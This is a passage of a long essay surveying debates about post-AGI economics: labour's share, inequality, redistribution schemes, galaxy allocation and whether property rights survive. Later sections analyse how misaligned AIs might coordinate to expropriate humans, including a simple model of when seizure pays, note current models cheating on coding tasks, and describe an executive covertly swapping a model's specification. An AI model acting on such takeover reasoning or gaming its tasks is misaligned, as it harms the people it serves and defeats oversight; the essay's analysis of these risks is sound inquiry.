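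Imas points to the automation of farming. Around 1900, about 40% of American workers were in farming, and now fewer than 2% are. Food became cheap, people could eat only so much, and they spent their extra income on other things. If AI makes most goods cheap, spending could shift again, towards services that people value partly because a human provides them. Imas also describes an experiment in which people bid for art prints, where making a print exclusive raised the value of human-made art by 44% and that of AI-generated art by 21%.

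A larger experiment, reported in *Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), suggests the opposite. It set up a market for simple computer games with 1,025 participants. Some participants designed games with the help of an AI coding agent, while an AI working alone designed other games in a single attempt, without being able to play them. In the main study, buyers were willing to pay an average of 47 cents to play an AI-designed game instead of a basic one, and 37 cents for a human-designed one, although the human designers had expected to do better than the AI. Games by professionals in creative industries also did worse than the AI's.

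Conlon and Schwardmann also varied whether buyers knew who had designed each game. Across their studies, the AI's games had an advantage of 6.8 cents when buyers didn't know and 6.0 cents when they did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So buyers weren't willing to pay noticeably more for human design. But the buyers never met the designer, and a game is easy to copy, so it has little of the exclusivity that mattered for the prints. The result is discouraging for people who hope to design mass-market products, but it is much weaker evidence about nursing or live music.

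Trammell accepts that even a mild preference for human services could, in principle, keep the labour share high. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) gives an example in which a person's satisfaction is

u = 10(1 − e⁻ᴷ) + (1 − e⁻ᴸ)

where K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L is the quantity of human services. Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human services only 1. But each extra machine-made good adds less than the one before, and prices follow what the last unit adds. If L stays at 1, human services receive about 9% of spending when K is 1, 52% when K is 5, and 99% when K is 10. Once everybody has a warehouse full of everything else, they would rather have a concert ticket than a second warehouse.

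Trammell nevertheless expects the labour share to fall towards zero, mainly because companies keep inventing new goods. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have argued that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts, and would spend nearly all their money on singers. Instead, people invented cars and smartphones, and still spend almost nothing on singers. AI would speed up such invention. Human services also take up the customer's time. Most people today wouldn't travel by horse even if the ride were free, because it is slow and bumpy, and they might similarly refuse a free human performance if something much better were available for the same hour.

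Imas answers that this concerns a distant limit, and that it is more useful to ask where spending goes as rich countries automate. Imas accepts that labour's share of the economy may fall but expects it to remain substantial. Rich households already spend relatively more on labour-intensive services. In a comment on the essay, Trammell replies that this was probably true in the Dark Ages too, and that people have since become hundreds of times richer without spending a noticeable share on human performers. Trammell's point is strong for performers. Spending on care and teaching has risen a great deal, but machines couldn't do that work, so the rise doesn't show how much people would pay for a human once machines could do it.

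Some jobs may remain human because the law requires it, as with judges, jurors and licensed professionals. Trammell told Patel that these rules seem "transitional", since political systems run by AI might become more efficient and outcompete the rest. Religious roles may be harder to automate. Benzell's example is a Jewish ceremony in which parents of a firstborn son pay five silver coins to a member of the priestly family. An AI can't take over the role by performing it better, because the community decides who counts as a priest. This could preserve some paid roles for as long as the community lasts, but probably not many.

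### How large the sector could be and who would pay

Estimates of the sector's present size depend heavily on which jobs are counted. Imas counts nearly 50 million American workers in fields such as education, care and hospitality, just under a third of all employment. Forethought notes that the American arts, entertainment and recreation sector makes up 1.1% of GDP, and its wages make up less than 0.6%. The first figure includes a lot of work that customers would happily leave to a machine, such as paperwork and cleaning, while the second leaves out teachers and nurses. Imas acknowledges that nobody has the data to settle the matter, which would require asking people what they would pay to keep a human doing each task.

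An economy of people selling services to each other also needs a steady inflow of money from people who own capital or receive dividends. The people selling services will spend part of their earnings on machine-made goods, and Patel points out that the machines don't spend that money on baristas in return.

Suppose owners of capital spend 10% of their income on human services, and workers spend half of theirs. For every $100 of capital income, owners pay workers $10, and workers' spending on each other's services raises total wages to $20. The labour share is then $20 out of $120, or about 17%. If owners spent only 1%, it would be about 2%.

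The spending habits of the very rich therefore matter, and the evidence from them is mixed. Mark Zuckerberg hires martial arts instructors and dancers, as Patel notes, but most of his fortune is in Meta shares, and Meta spends heavily on data centres. Owners who reinvest nearly everything will also tend to become richer than those who spend, so the share of income that reaches human workers could shrink even if nobody's tastes change. Imas thinks owners would spend more once returns on investment fell, but new uses for capital could keep returns high for a long time.

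Governments could also keep paying humans to teach and provide care after AI became cheaper. In many countries they already employ most teachers and fund much of the care. These wages would depend on tax revenue from the AI economy and on voters still being able to decide how governments spend it.

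## Capital income and permanent inequality

When people earn little from work, they have to live on what they own or what others give them, and wealth today is distributed far more unequally than pay. If courts and governments still honoured property rights after AGI, today's distribution of wealth might permanently determine everyone's economic position.

### Why money might buy more after AGI

Rudolf's argument that capital will matter more than ever starts from how hard it is to buy talent today. A rich person can easily buy machines, but exceptional people are rare, hard for outsiders to recognise and often committed to their own projects. With AGI, a buyer could run as many copies of an excellent AI researcher as the budget allowed, and the copies would work on whatever the buyer chose.

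The same change closes the usual routes to wealth and influence for people who start without either. A venture capital fund could pay AIs to run hundreds of start-ups instead of looking for founders. Scientists and writers would compete with AIs that do the same work better. Rudolf expects politics to change least, because most people probably want human politicians. Outside politics, children would inherit their parents' place in society and have almost no way to leave it.

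Rudolf doesn't predict material poverty. Rudolf's best case is something like a richer and more unequal Norway that lives off AI instead of oil, where everyone is comfortable but hardly anyone can change anything. *The Intelligence Curse*, which contains a later version of the essay, summarises the risk as power structures becoming "permanent and frozen". Rudolf has since complained that readers focused on the gap between rich and poor people, when Rudolf's main worry was that states and companies would lose their reasons to care about people at all.

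Rich organisations often lose to poorer ones today, partly because a small group of people can outdo a much larger company. OpenAI released a popular chatbot before Google, even though Google had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and had far more money and data. If AIs did the research instead, they could be copied, and small groups would lose this advantage. Owners with equally good AIs could still back different projects, so some fortunes would rise and others fall, but mostly among people who were already rich.

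### When accumulation raises capital's share

In *Capital in the Twenty-first Century* (2013), the economist Thomas Piketty argued that because the rich save more and earn higher returns, wealth concentrates over generations unless wars, taxes or spendthrift heirs interrupt the process. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about a fully automated future. They base this on the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital. If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of equipment and firms respond by using 20% more equipment per worker, the elasticity is 2.

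A standard production function with a constant elasticity σ is

Y = [a·K^s + (1 − a)·L^s]^(1/s), where s = (σ − 1)/σ

Here Y is output, K is capital, a is a weight between 0 and 1, and L is labour, counted so that a worker who becomes twice as productive counts as two. (When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes Y = K^a·L^(1 − a).) If owners and workers each earn what they add to output, then

capital income ÷ labour income = [a/(1 − a)]·(K/L)^((σ − 1)/σ)

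The last exponent is negative when σ is below 1 and positive when it is above 1. With an elasticity of 0.5, doubling capital per worker cuts the return on each unit of capital, relative to the wage, to a quarter, so owners' income halves relative to workers' even though owners have twice as much capital. Trammell and Patel illustrate this case with a third hammer, which adds little when people have only two hands. With an elasticity of 2, the relative return falls by only 29%, so owners' income rises by 41% relative to workers'.

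The next table starts with capital earning 40% of all income and shows its share after capital per worker has grown.

| Elasticity | Capital per worker grows 10-fold | Capital per worker grows 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6% | 0.07% |
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 68% | 95% |

Capital's share of income in rich countries has mostly stayed between 20% and 40%. This is consistent with a low elasticity of substitution if technology made workers more productive about as fast as capital accumulated, so that the ratio of capital to effective labour (K/L) hardly changed. Trammell and Patel also cite a review by Knoblach and colleagues (2019) of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found robust evidence that capital does not easily replace labour in the American economy. Steady growth is further evidence, since growth should have accelerated if machines could multiply without workers.

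All these estimates come from economies in which machines needed people. They show that Piketty's mechanism was weak in the past, but they can't be used to predict the elasticity once robots could build and run other robots.

### Whether capital's share would reach 100%

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht accepts much of this. He cites most empirical estimates in putting the historical elasticity "well below one", and finds it plausible that AI will raise it. But an elasticity above 1 only gives the direction of change in capital's share, which could climb to 70% or 80% and stop there.

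Albrecht argues that labour's share can fall to zero only if machines are perfect substitutes for people in everything or capital keeps accumulating forever. For capital to keep accumulating, one more machine must always earn enough to cover its loss of value and give savers a reason to save instead of spend. Fast progress makes this harder, because next year's chips make this year's obsolete. If equipment loses 30% of its value a year and savers want a 3% return, a new machine has to earn 33% a year, however many machines already exist.

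This hurdle is probably less of an obstacle than it looks. A machine that costs $100 and adds $20 a year to output returns 20%, which is short of 33%. If progress halves its price, the same $20 is a return of 40%. If progress stops, machines no longer become obsolete and ordinary wear is the only depreciation left. With Albrecht's example of 5% for wear, the hurdle would fall to 8%. Scarce land and energy are a better reason to expect accumulation to stop, but landowners could then collect the income that other owners of capital no longer earned, and workers might receive little of it.

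Albrecht is right that Trammell and Patel move quickly to the extreme case, but inequality could become severe well before that point. The poorest half of Americans own about 1% of publicly traded shares. If all capital were that concentrated and everyone earned the same wage, the poorest half would receive about 30% of total income with capital's share at 40%, and about 11% with it at 80%.

### How equal fortunes drift apart

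A Gini coefficient is 0 if everyone has the same amount and close to 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put the US coefficient at 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for shares. If nearly all income came from capital, the Gini coefficient for income would be at least as high as the one for wealth. The highest income Gini coefficient ever recorded for a country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

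It could easily be higher than 0.75, because people own different kinds of capital. Poorer Americans hold about half their wealth in housing, and an ordinary house near Kansas City contributes nothing to an AI supply chain. The fastest-growing companies are often private, which keeps small investors out. According to Phenomenal World's *Orbital Enclosure* (2026), SpaceX first sold shares to the public in June 2026, at a price that soon made Elon Musk the first dollar trillionaire.

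People who start out equal can also drift apart. Suppose two people each own $1 million and earn 20% a year. One spends 1% of the fortune annually and the other spends 10%, so the fortunes grow by 19% and 10%. After n years the first is larger by a factor of

(1.19 ÷ 1.10)ⁿ

The first owner has about 2.2 times as much wealth as the second after ten years and 51 times as much after 50 years, when they have $6 billion and $117 million. The second owner spends more each year for the first three decades. After that, the first owner spends more, while still spending only 1% of their wealth each year.

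The second owner still becomes 117 times richer. But after full automation, a family that runs down its fortune can no longer rebuild it by earning wages. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and without a job or a transfer they would have nothing to invest.

The example also shows the difference between two predictions that people tend to conflate. In Rudolf's scenario, everyone gets roughly the same return and society stays as it was when AGI arrived, whereas in Trammell and Patel's, owners keep changing places in the wealth ranking. At the growth rates above, the careful millionaire would overtake an extravagant billionaire after 88 years. The division between people who own capital and people who don't lasts in both scenarios.

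Trammell and Patel expect rich families to protect themselves against extravagant heirs with trusts that limit spending, perhaps run by AIs that nobody can talk out of their instructions. Charitable foundations could grow in a similar way. American law requires them to spend 5% of their assets a year, which would hardly slow the growth of one earning 50%. All of this assumes that people can still manage their money sensibly or choose AIs that will, which Zvi lists among the unstated premises of their essay.

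### Alexander's objections

*It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Alexander's January 2025 reply to Rudolf, gives several reasons why inequality might not become permanent. Some of them assume that present institutions will persist.

Alexander considers taxation the most likely of these. Voters who tolerate billionaires as necessary for economic growth may be less patient with "immortal unemployed plutocrats", and could tax large fortunes enough that they grow more slowly than the economy. This requires elections that still affect policy, AIs that obey the government over their makers, and officials who can value enormous private holdings and collect tax on them. It therefore assumes that more of today's institutions survive than Rudolf's argument does.

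Such taxes could last. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) argues that democracies can still commit to peaceful redistribution in the far future. Trammell and Patel add that governments would no longer have to leave people most of their earnings to keep them working. But capital would also become easier to move. Suppose an investor has equal holdings in two countries and puts all new money into the one with lower taxes. At 5% returns, it takes around a decade for the holdings there to become twice as large as those in the other country, but at 100% returns it takes no more than a year. Trammell and Patel therefore think a capital tax would have to be global.

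Albrecht objects that even a global tax can't stop owners from saving less. If they require a certain return after tax, they build fewer machines until the return before tax rises enough to provide it, and workers with fewer machines earn lower wages. This is a serious problem while most people live on wages, but it matters much less after full automation, when there is little pay left to lose. Unlimited accumulation is also possible only if returns stay above what savers require, and a tax can take part of that excess. If capital earns 20% and savers require 5%, a tax on half the return would slow growth but still leave owners 10%, which gives them a reason to invest.

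Another option is a flat tax on spending, with the revenue paid back to everyone in equal amounts. This wouldn't discourage saving, but Trammell and Patel point out that it wouldn't stop wealth from concentrating either. They also suggest heavier taxes on large inheritances and a minimum rate of spending. A rule that everyone must spend 10% of their wealth each year would have kept the two fortunes in the example equal.

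Alexander next raises the objection that heirs divide fortunes, though he doubts that it matters much, since some rich people would have few children. If each owner has four children, each child inherits a quarter of the fortune and each grandchild a sixteenth. At a 20% return, however, a fortune grows 237-fold in 30 years, so each of the four children would end up 59 times as rich as the parent had been. Each would still hold a smaller share of the world's wealth than the parent did, unlike an only child, whose share would not shrink. The objection also depends on owners dying and on law or custom splitting their estates.

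Space settlement might make inequality less visible without narrowing the gap in wealth. There are about 3,000 billionaires and 400 billion stars in the galaxy, so the rich could settle on one world and everyone else on others. Or each of the rich could rule a colony and compete for settlers by offering good conditions. Most people would then never meet anyone much richer than their neighbours. The competing colonies would need no stock market or tax office, but their rulers would have to want human subjects and let them leave.

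The objection that depends least on present institutions is that the rich may have little left to buy. If machines can make almost anything, a fortune gives its owner a better claim to old paintings and land on Earth but not a noticeably better life. People without capital would still need access to the machines or their products, and Alexander usually assumes a basic income would provide this access.

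A basic income could create new inequalities. Alexander imagines a basic income of $50,000 a year and a first year in which investments grow 1,000-fold. Someone who invests half of the first payment has $25 million a year later, while a friend who spends it all has only the next $50,000 payment. After a thousand years, people alive today would be vastly richer than anyone born later. The example assumes that small savers can earn the same returns as the rich, which Trammell and Patel doubt.

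In a follow-up a year later, *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, Alexander described rule by a few rich people as a "tiny shoreline" between extinction and plenty for all. Even in that case, Alexander thought, everyone else would live well, because some of the rich have promised to give a lot away. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has pledged 10%, which might be enough to give each person a moon. This depends on the donors keeping both their fortunes and their present values.

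### Cash, shares and shares that nobody may sell

Governments that wanted to replace wages could hand out income or the capital that produces it. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) ranks the main proposals by how much control they give citizens over capital. Cash gives the least, because citizens can influence companies only by voting for the politicians who tax and regulate them. With a sovereign wealth fund, the state owns shares and pays out the dividends. It can also vote as a shareholder, and it still collects dividends if a company moves abroad. Under universal basic capital, citizens own the shares themselves, and the state may or may not let them sell.

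| What citizens get | Who controls the capital | How a citizen could lose the income |
|---|---|---|
| Cash dividend | Private owners, whom the state taxes | The state stops taxing or paying |
| Payments from a state fund | The state, as shareholder | The state keeps or diverts the money |
| Shares they may sell | Citizens, until they sell | They sell, or invest badly |
| Shares they may not sell | Citizens, within limits | The companies fail, or the state changes the rules |

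Cash is the simplest thing for a government to provide, and people who want security can use it to buy shares. Trammell and Ho give three reasons why a government might provide capital instead. People used to living on wages may save too little. If a few owners controlled everything, they could endanger everybody else, so widespread ownership also protects people who don't care about owning anything. A large fund may also be able to invest where small savers can't.

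The usual worry about cash payments is that a state has no need to keep supporting people whose work it doesn't need. Trammell and Ho think this may be too pessimistic, since every rich country already supports large numbers of elderly and disabled people. However, those people have votes and working relatives, and at least the relatives would no longer have jobs. As an example of a stronger guarantee, Trammell and Ho describe giving citizens switches that can shut down equipment they own, which would replace workers' current power to strike. They acknowledge that putting such switches on critical infrastructure would be immensely risky.

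Giving citizens shares they can sell protects them from the state but not from their own mistakes or bad luck. A ban on sales would protect them from these only if it also covered borrowing, because someone who pledges a lifetime of dividends to a lender has in effect sold the shares. The state could also limit borrowing against a cash dividend, as American law does for Social Security. Both bans together would prevent destitution but wouldn't keep wealth equal, because richer owners would reinvest their dividends while citizens who spent all of theirs would own a shrinking fraction of the economy.

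In *AI 2040*, citizens receive a cash dividend that reaches $1.6 million a year in 2035, two years after it begins, according to *Introducing Plan A*. The dividend is tied to the supply of computing power, so citizens benefit from growth without owning shares, for as long as the government keeps the formula.

### The dispute over tradable galaxies

*AI 2040* relies on ownership to allocate resources in space, through the tradable claims in its epilogue. The critic who objected to these claims in July 2026 thought they would make today's wealth inequality permanent. The critic also feared that, because the AI Futures Project is recommending the plan, its calling this outcome tolerable would make it more likely.

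The critic cites Russia after the Soviet Union as a precedent. Citizens received vouchers for shares in state companies, many sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few people controlled much of the economy. A rough calculation shows how this might happen with galaxies. Suppose 20 billion galaxies are within reach and together they are worth as much as everything people own today, about $500 trillion. Each galaxy would cost $25,000. If they were divided equally among eight billion people, each person would get two and a half, worth $62,500. A trillionaire could buy 40 million.

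The comparison with Russia is imperfect because many Russians sold their vouchers during an economic collapse, when they needed money and had little idea what the vouchers were worth. People in *AI 2040* have large dividends and good AI advisers, so few would have to sell in a hurry. Those who care more about the next 50 years than the next billion years would still sell, and their descendants would have no say in the decision.

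Whether this inequality matters depends on how people use their galaxies. Few people could enjoy a thousand galaxies much more than one if they used them for luxuries. The critic replies that more energy would eventually let people live longer. If people can run their minds on machines, someone with a thousand galaxies could live about a thousand times longer than someone with one. Owners would notice the difference only after using up a whole galaxy, an almost unimaginably long time from now, so it is a weaker grievance than poverty is today. The grievance is stronger for anyone who wants to use the resources to create other happy lives.

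One remedy is to give everyone a share of space that they can't sell, lease for a thousand years or use as collateral. The law already restricts the sale of some things, including organs and most pension rights. One objection is that a ban blocks trades that would benefit both sides. Someone who never wants to leave Earth might gladly exchange a distant galaxy for a house by the sea. Supporters of the ban reply that people can't sell themselves into slavery either, however willing they are, and that nearly everyone would find some use for their share. The comparison with slavery is convincing for whatever a person needs to stay alive, but much less so for a second or third galaxy. Protecting a minimum share and letting people trade the rest would answer much of the objection.

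The critic's other remedy is to leave most of space unallocated. People could first divide up everything within 1,000 light-years, and later generations could decide about each shell beyond that. A reader pointed out that someone could win the later rounds by making many copies of themselves. The critic suggested counting all the copies as one person, which would require a rule about how much a copy may change before it becomes a different person.

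Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* similarly proposes delaying decisions about space and making new global arrangements explicitly temporary. That would leave time to correct mistakes, including a bad first allocation. But someone would still have to end the arrangements on time, and those who had benefited from them would have both the means and a reason to extend them.

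## Whether property rights would hold

Ownership, like a ban on selling galaxies or a cap on inheritance, works only if somebody enforces it. In practice, a title is a record plus somebody who will act on it. A land registry records who owns a house, and a company or its agent keeps a list of shareholders. If a stranger moves into the house, the owner goes to court, the court checks the record and orders the stranger out, and an officer removes the stranger if necessary. If the stranger has armed friends, the police come, and the army can back up the police. The record protects the owner only if the people at each of these steps are able and willing to do their part.

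Today a government that wanted to seize every house would need many people to cooperate. Once AIs do the policing and fighting, a title will protect an owner only if those AIs enforce it. Whether they do will depend on their training, their goals and who can give them orders.

### Shares and galaxies

In *On Owning Galaxies* (January 2026), the AI safety researcher Simon Lermen argues that people who expect shares in AI companies to buy galaxies lack imagination, because they picture the present system with larger sums of money. He thinks many specific things would have to go right for humans just to survive superintelligence. He considers property even more fragile, since titles are entries in government databases that people already ignore when they can.

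Lermen's main reason is that property needs force behind it. The Aztecs had gold, but the Spanish had more military power and took it. Lermen doubts that a chief executive with sole control of a superintelligence would leave because the board had the legal right to dismiss them. A misaligned superintelligence, meaning one whose goals differ from those its makers intended, would have even less reason to respect the board's legal authority. It could also stay within the law and persuade people to sign away their property.

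Lermen adds that a well-aligned AI might not preserve today's fortunes either. If it cared about humanity as a whole, it would have no obvious reason to protect the distribution of wealth that existed when it arrived. It might still leave property titles alone for a while, because people plan their lives around them and sudden confiscation would frighten them. Those concerns favor changing ownership slowly, but they hardly justify letting early investors keep galaxies.

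Zvi similarly objects that Trammell and Patel's essay treats property as secure while recommending heavy taxes on wealth, which he considers the gentle way of not respecting property. He also sees a problem whether or not AIs may own things. If they may not, he thinks they will find it very difficult to operate and trade. If they may, he thinks they will invest better than people and end up with all the capital, even if nobody takes anything from a human. If people lost their wealth too slowly, he would expect the AIs to coordinate to seize it while respecting one another's property.

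An AI without property could still trade on an owner's behalf, as employees do for companies now, so a ban on AI ownership seems less impractical than Zvi suggests. AI systems already cannot legally own property. In *From Slaves to Synths?*, Chesterman (2026) examines why legal systems treat corporations and other non-humans as persons. Some reasons are practical, such as accountability, and others appeal to moral worth, but Chesterman finds that neither kind is yet sufficient to grant AI legal personhood.

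### An AI that follows its specification

Alexander, whom Lermen had listed as "perhaps" one of the people expecting to trade shares for galaxies, replied in the comments that property might well not survive, but defended its survival as one of many possible outcomes. AI companies already train models to follow a specification, a document that describes how a model should behave. Alexander expects future specifications to keep requiring the AI to serve its users, obey national law and defer to some corporate board, which the government would later join. Companies may have little time to change this approach between developing an AI that is a good remote worker and developing superintelligence. If the superintelligence then gave policymakers good advice, the new order would develop from the old one, and money could keep its value partly because nobody had time to replace it.

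Someone inside the company might rewrite the specification to serve themselves. Alexander thinks this would be hard because the alignment team, shareholders and government would all object. As evidence, Alexander says OpenAI's chief executive has not even managed to stop safety researchers from leaving to found competitors. Another commenter described a quieter method, in which each step would look harmless by itself. An executive could define the specification as whatever document carries the company's digital signature, keep a copy of the signing key, and replace the text at the last moment.

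One reader answered that current models cheat on programming tasks, so they can't have internalized their specifications very deeply. Another thought the cheating was a special case, because training had rewarded it on those tasks. That explanation is somewhat reassuring about today's models, but a company that rewards the wrong behavior in a superintelligence may not be able to correct the mistake. Lermen replied that a model might understand its specification perfectly without being motivated to follow it.

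OpenAI's specification also tells models not to act as enforcers of law or morality, which Lermen thinks contradicts the idea that they would uphold property. The contradiction is only partial, because obeying the law is different from enforcing it. An AI that never trespasses will leave an owner's house alone, but it won't remove somebody else who has moved in. Property titles would still need people or AIs whose job is to enforce them. These enforcers would need to know which court or government to obey if several disagreed, and a specification designed for chatbots hardly covers that.

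### Why AIs might want human titles to last

Alexander's reply holds only if companies get alignment right. In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi argues that even AIs with goals of their own would have reason to respect human property if they owned property too. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI laboratories.

Assadi's argument starts with Alaska, whose total wealth, excluding federal property, is about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to take that wealth, and they would win any war over it. Assadi thinks they refrain mainly because owners everywhere would wonder who was next, and people who expect to lose their property stop working and investing. Soviet Russia tried something close to general expropriation between 1918 and 1921. In the podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Assadi told Filan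 that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. Russia was also fighting a civil war at the time, so expropriation can't account for the whole collapse.

An AI with savings would have similar worries. Even a paperclip maximiser, the standard example of a powerful AI with a pointless goal, could work, invest and spend its income on paperclips. Before joining a revolt, it would compare the paperclips it might gain with those it might lose. An AI without rights would have much less to lose. Assadi would give rights only to AIs with consistent goals of their own, which excludes current models.

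In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) make a related proposal to let AIs make contracts and hold property. Their game-theoretic models suggest that, under present law, humans and AIs would each do best by permanently disempowering or destroying the other, even though the fight would harm both. They think these rights could reduce that risk. Assadi reads the proposal as assuming that AIs will want to buy human labour. Assadi's version doesn't need this assumption, since it allows for humans who do no useful work and live entirely on what they own.

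Assadi accepts that the argument fails if one AI becomes powerful enough to need nobody else, and gives a 5–10% chance to the rapid software improvement that might produce such an AI. Assadi puts the risk of an outcome like human extinction or enslavement at roughly 5–10% if AIs get property rights and perhaps twice that if they don't.

In *Give AIs a stake in the future*, Patel compares AIs to Americans with six-figure salaries, who give up roughly 20% of their income to support old people, most of whom they have never met. Patel says they pay because emigrating or becoming outlaws would be worse. A reader objected that these workers expect to grow old themselves, whereas AIs will never become human.

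### Whether AIs need the same system

AIs might need law less than people do. *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene* (2024), a University of Oxford lecture abstract, observes that governing by rules helps people because they can process only limited information, are prone to favouritism and struggle to coordinate in large numbers. Agents without these limitations have less reason to value the rule of law.

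*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes what AIs could use instead. They might inspect each other's minds for dishonesty, redesign themselves so that others can verify their intentions, or build another AI that both sides trust, as the American and Chinese AIs do in *AI 2027*. People couldn't safely join such arrangements, because they couldn't tell a trustworthy design from one that would cheat them.

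Assadi doubts that these methods would remove every problem of trust. Neural networks are opaque even to themselves, and one party could hide a back door in a jointly built AI. These are good reasons to expect the first generations of AIs to rely on contracts and courts. They apply less to later generations, since AIs that would gain a great deal from trusting each other could design successors whose minds are easier to check.

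Even AIs that need property law don't necessarily need the human version. During the transition they would have a reason to use it, because humans start out owning nearly all the computing power, capital and factories. Patel points out that companies run by AIs could build their own civilisation in the desert, but would grow much faster by leasing car factories and power contracts from people. This reason disappears once machines have built enough factories of their own. The remaining reason would be the difficulty of switching, since the AIs' contracts with each other would refer to the existing property registers. Switching may be easy, though, as the AIs could copy their own entries into a new register and leave out the human ones.

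### Whether AIs could leave humans out

Assadi expects that an AI that helped rob humans would fear being robbed next. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody who sees a farmer take eggs from a hen concludes that the farmer steals from people. AIs could likewise respect each other's property but not ours.

A simple calculation gives the amount of fear that would deter an AI. Suppose humans own a fraction h of all wealth and the AIs seize it, dividing it in proportion to what each already has. Each AI's wealth is multiplied by 1/(1 − h). If the seizure also creates a probability p that the AI will later lose everything, the AI gains on average only if

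(1 − p)/(1 − h) > 1, which means p < h

If humans own half of everything, an AI would need to see a risk of failure above 50% before it decided against seizing their property, but if they own 1%, a risk just above 1% is enough. On this reasoning, people are safer with a small share of the world's wealth than with a large one. The calculation leaves out the resources lost in the fight and the investment lost afterwards, both of which give the AI more reason to leave human property alone.

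The size of p depends on which owners the AIs would expropriate. If owners lose their property when they stop being useful, every AI that expects a better model to replace it has reason to worry. Filan suggested that some AIs might avoid becoming obsolete by being upgraded, and so have nothing to fear. Assadi answered that weaker AIs might then refuse to work for the same wages, or destroy their own data centres so that there was nothing left to steal.

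AIs would have much less to fear from a rule that only AIs can own property, because an obsolete AI could still own it. Such a division can last. Slavery survived in the United States until 1865, while white people's property was fairly secure. Assadi replies that there are many possible divisions besides humans against AIs, and that AIs of different kinds working in mixed organisations might not choose that one. One argument for giving AIs rights is that it would make this division less obvious.

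Assadi also compares humans to a man selling ice cream on the beach, who doesn't understand Amazon's corporate structure but is safe from expropriation by Amazon. The comparison shows that a large gap in sophistication doesn't have to lead to theft. But the ice cream seller is protected by courts and police that Amazon doesn't control, and humans might have no such protection from AIs.

Governments have often taken one group's property without ruining everyone else's. England dissolved its monasteries after 1535. In *The Long-Run Impact of the Dissolution of the English Monasteries*, Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer (2021) found that this created a market in land that nobody had been able to sell before. They report that the affected parishes later had more innovation, higher farm yields and more industry. Because the study compares parishes, it could miss a nationwide loss of confidence, but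 no general collapse like Russia's followed.

Investors also return to places where they have lost property. Hajzler (2011), in *Resource Based FDI and Expropriation in Developing Economies*, describes repeated cycles of foreign investment and expropriation in mining and oil, including in Bolivia and Venezuela. There is even some evidence that developing countries likely to expropriate attract investment more successfully in natural resources than in other sectors. These cases are strong evidence against the idea that any expropriation endangers all property. Soviet Russia is weaker evidence for that idea than it seems, because the Bolsheviks threatened nearly every owner at once.

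Assadi's stronger historical point is that conquerors rarely take everything. The Aztec royal family joined the Spanish nobility, and some Indian princes kept their lands throughout British rule. Assadi argues that expelling the Cherokees in the nineteenth century was a mistake even in selfish terms, because it gave other tribes good reason to distrust American treaties and fight harder. But that risk didn't prevent the expulsion. In Tasmania, British settlers almost wiped out the native population, which Assadi blames on an enormous technological gap and the lack of any shared legal system. Assadi therefore wants AIs inside the property system before the technological gap between them and humans grows.

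Even if most AIs saw no advantage in theft, a few might try it. Filan imagined that each AI had a 0.5% chance of expropriating humans and that the first attempt encouraged others. With 1,000 AIs deciding independently, the chance of at least one attempt would be over 99%. Assadi thought other AIs might police such behaviour to protect the system. Human property rights would then depend on AIs being willing to fight for them, which is a much stronger condition than AIs not stealing.

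### Owners who contribute nothing

Owners could also lose their position without any theft. Beren Millidge imagines a peaceful transition in which the rule of law survives and humans begin with all the capital, but still expects their control to fade. The precedent is the landed aristocracy, who controlled politics before the Industrial Revolution and owned most of the land, then the main form of capital. Industry needed huge investments, so aristocrats seemed well placed to profit, but within one or two centuries they had become minor players or irrelevant.

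Millidge first points to new kinds of capital, such as factories and railways, which earned more than farmland. New firms took most of the growth, and an aristocrat who had invested across existing businesses would have missed many of them. Investors today have the same difficulty with start-ups. Millidge expects AI to create forms of capital that are hard even to recognise at first.

Investors also can't capture all the value their money creates, because they know less about a business than the people or AIs running it. Suppose human investors charge every AI-run firm 20% a year for capital because they can't tell which firms are exceptional. A firm that earns 50% keeps the other 30% and needs less outside money next time. If humans lose 1% of their share to AIs in each round of investment and never regain any, their share after n rounds is 0.99ⁿ of its starting value. It falls to half after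 69 rounds and to 0.1% after about 690. Millidge thinks the real loss would be much larger, since existing owners probably capture less than half of new value today.

People could own the AI economy on paper long after they have stopped directing it. Shareholders with money in hundreds of companies rarely pay close attention to any one of them, and managers know far more about what is going on. Shareholders would have even less control if the managers were AIs smarter and faster than any of them.

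The analogy is good evidence that a dominant class can lose its economic position without general confiscation. It is weaker evidence about what AIs will do, because industrialists could own their factories and AIs currently can't own anything. If the law stays that way, the leaked value goes to human founders and managers, so different people become rich but the wealth stays with humanity. Millidge's argument therefore holds only if AIs can keep what they earn, either legally or because nobody stops them. Millidge recommends preventing autonomous AIs that can copy and support themselves, and sees little commercial reason to build them.

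Investors also have more bargaining power now than they had with many early factories, whose owners could start with a small loan and reinvest the profits. Leading AI companies have needed enormous outside investment and have given investors large stakes in return. Investors might lose this advantage if AI-run firms become able to grow from very little capital.

Wider voting rights and taxes on inherited land also contributed to the aristocracy's decline, so its history doesn't isolate the economic mechanism. After AGI, politics could instead protect humans' share of wealth. If a tax moved 0.1% of the AIs' wealth to humans in each round, the human share in the example above would settle at about 9% instead of falling towards zero. Millidge expects human political power to outlast economic power and thinks people would probably live much better than today. A commenter on Patel's essay was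 more doubtful, and could think of few or no groups that had kept their political power after losing all their economic power.

Assadi and Millidge disagree about whether to let AIs own property, but both expect AIs to end up with most of the world's wealth. Giving AIs property rights would make theft less attractive to them but would dilute humans' share of wealth faster. People might reasonably accept that tradeoff if they mainly want to be safe and comfortable, but not if they want to remain in charge.

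### Three cases

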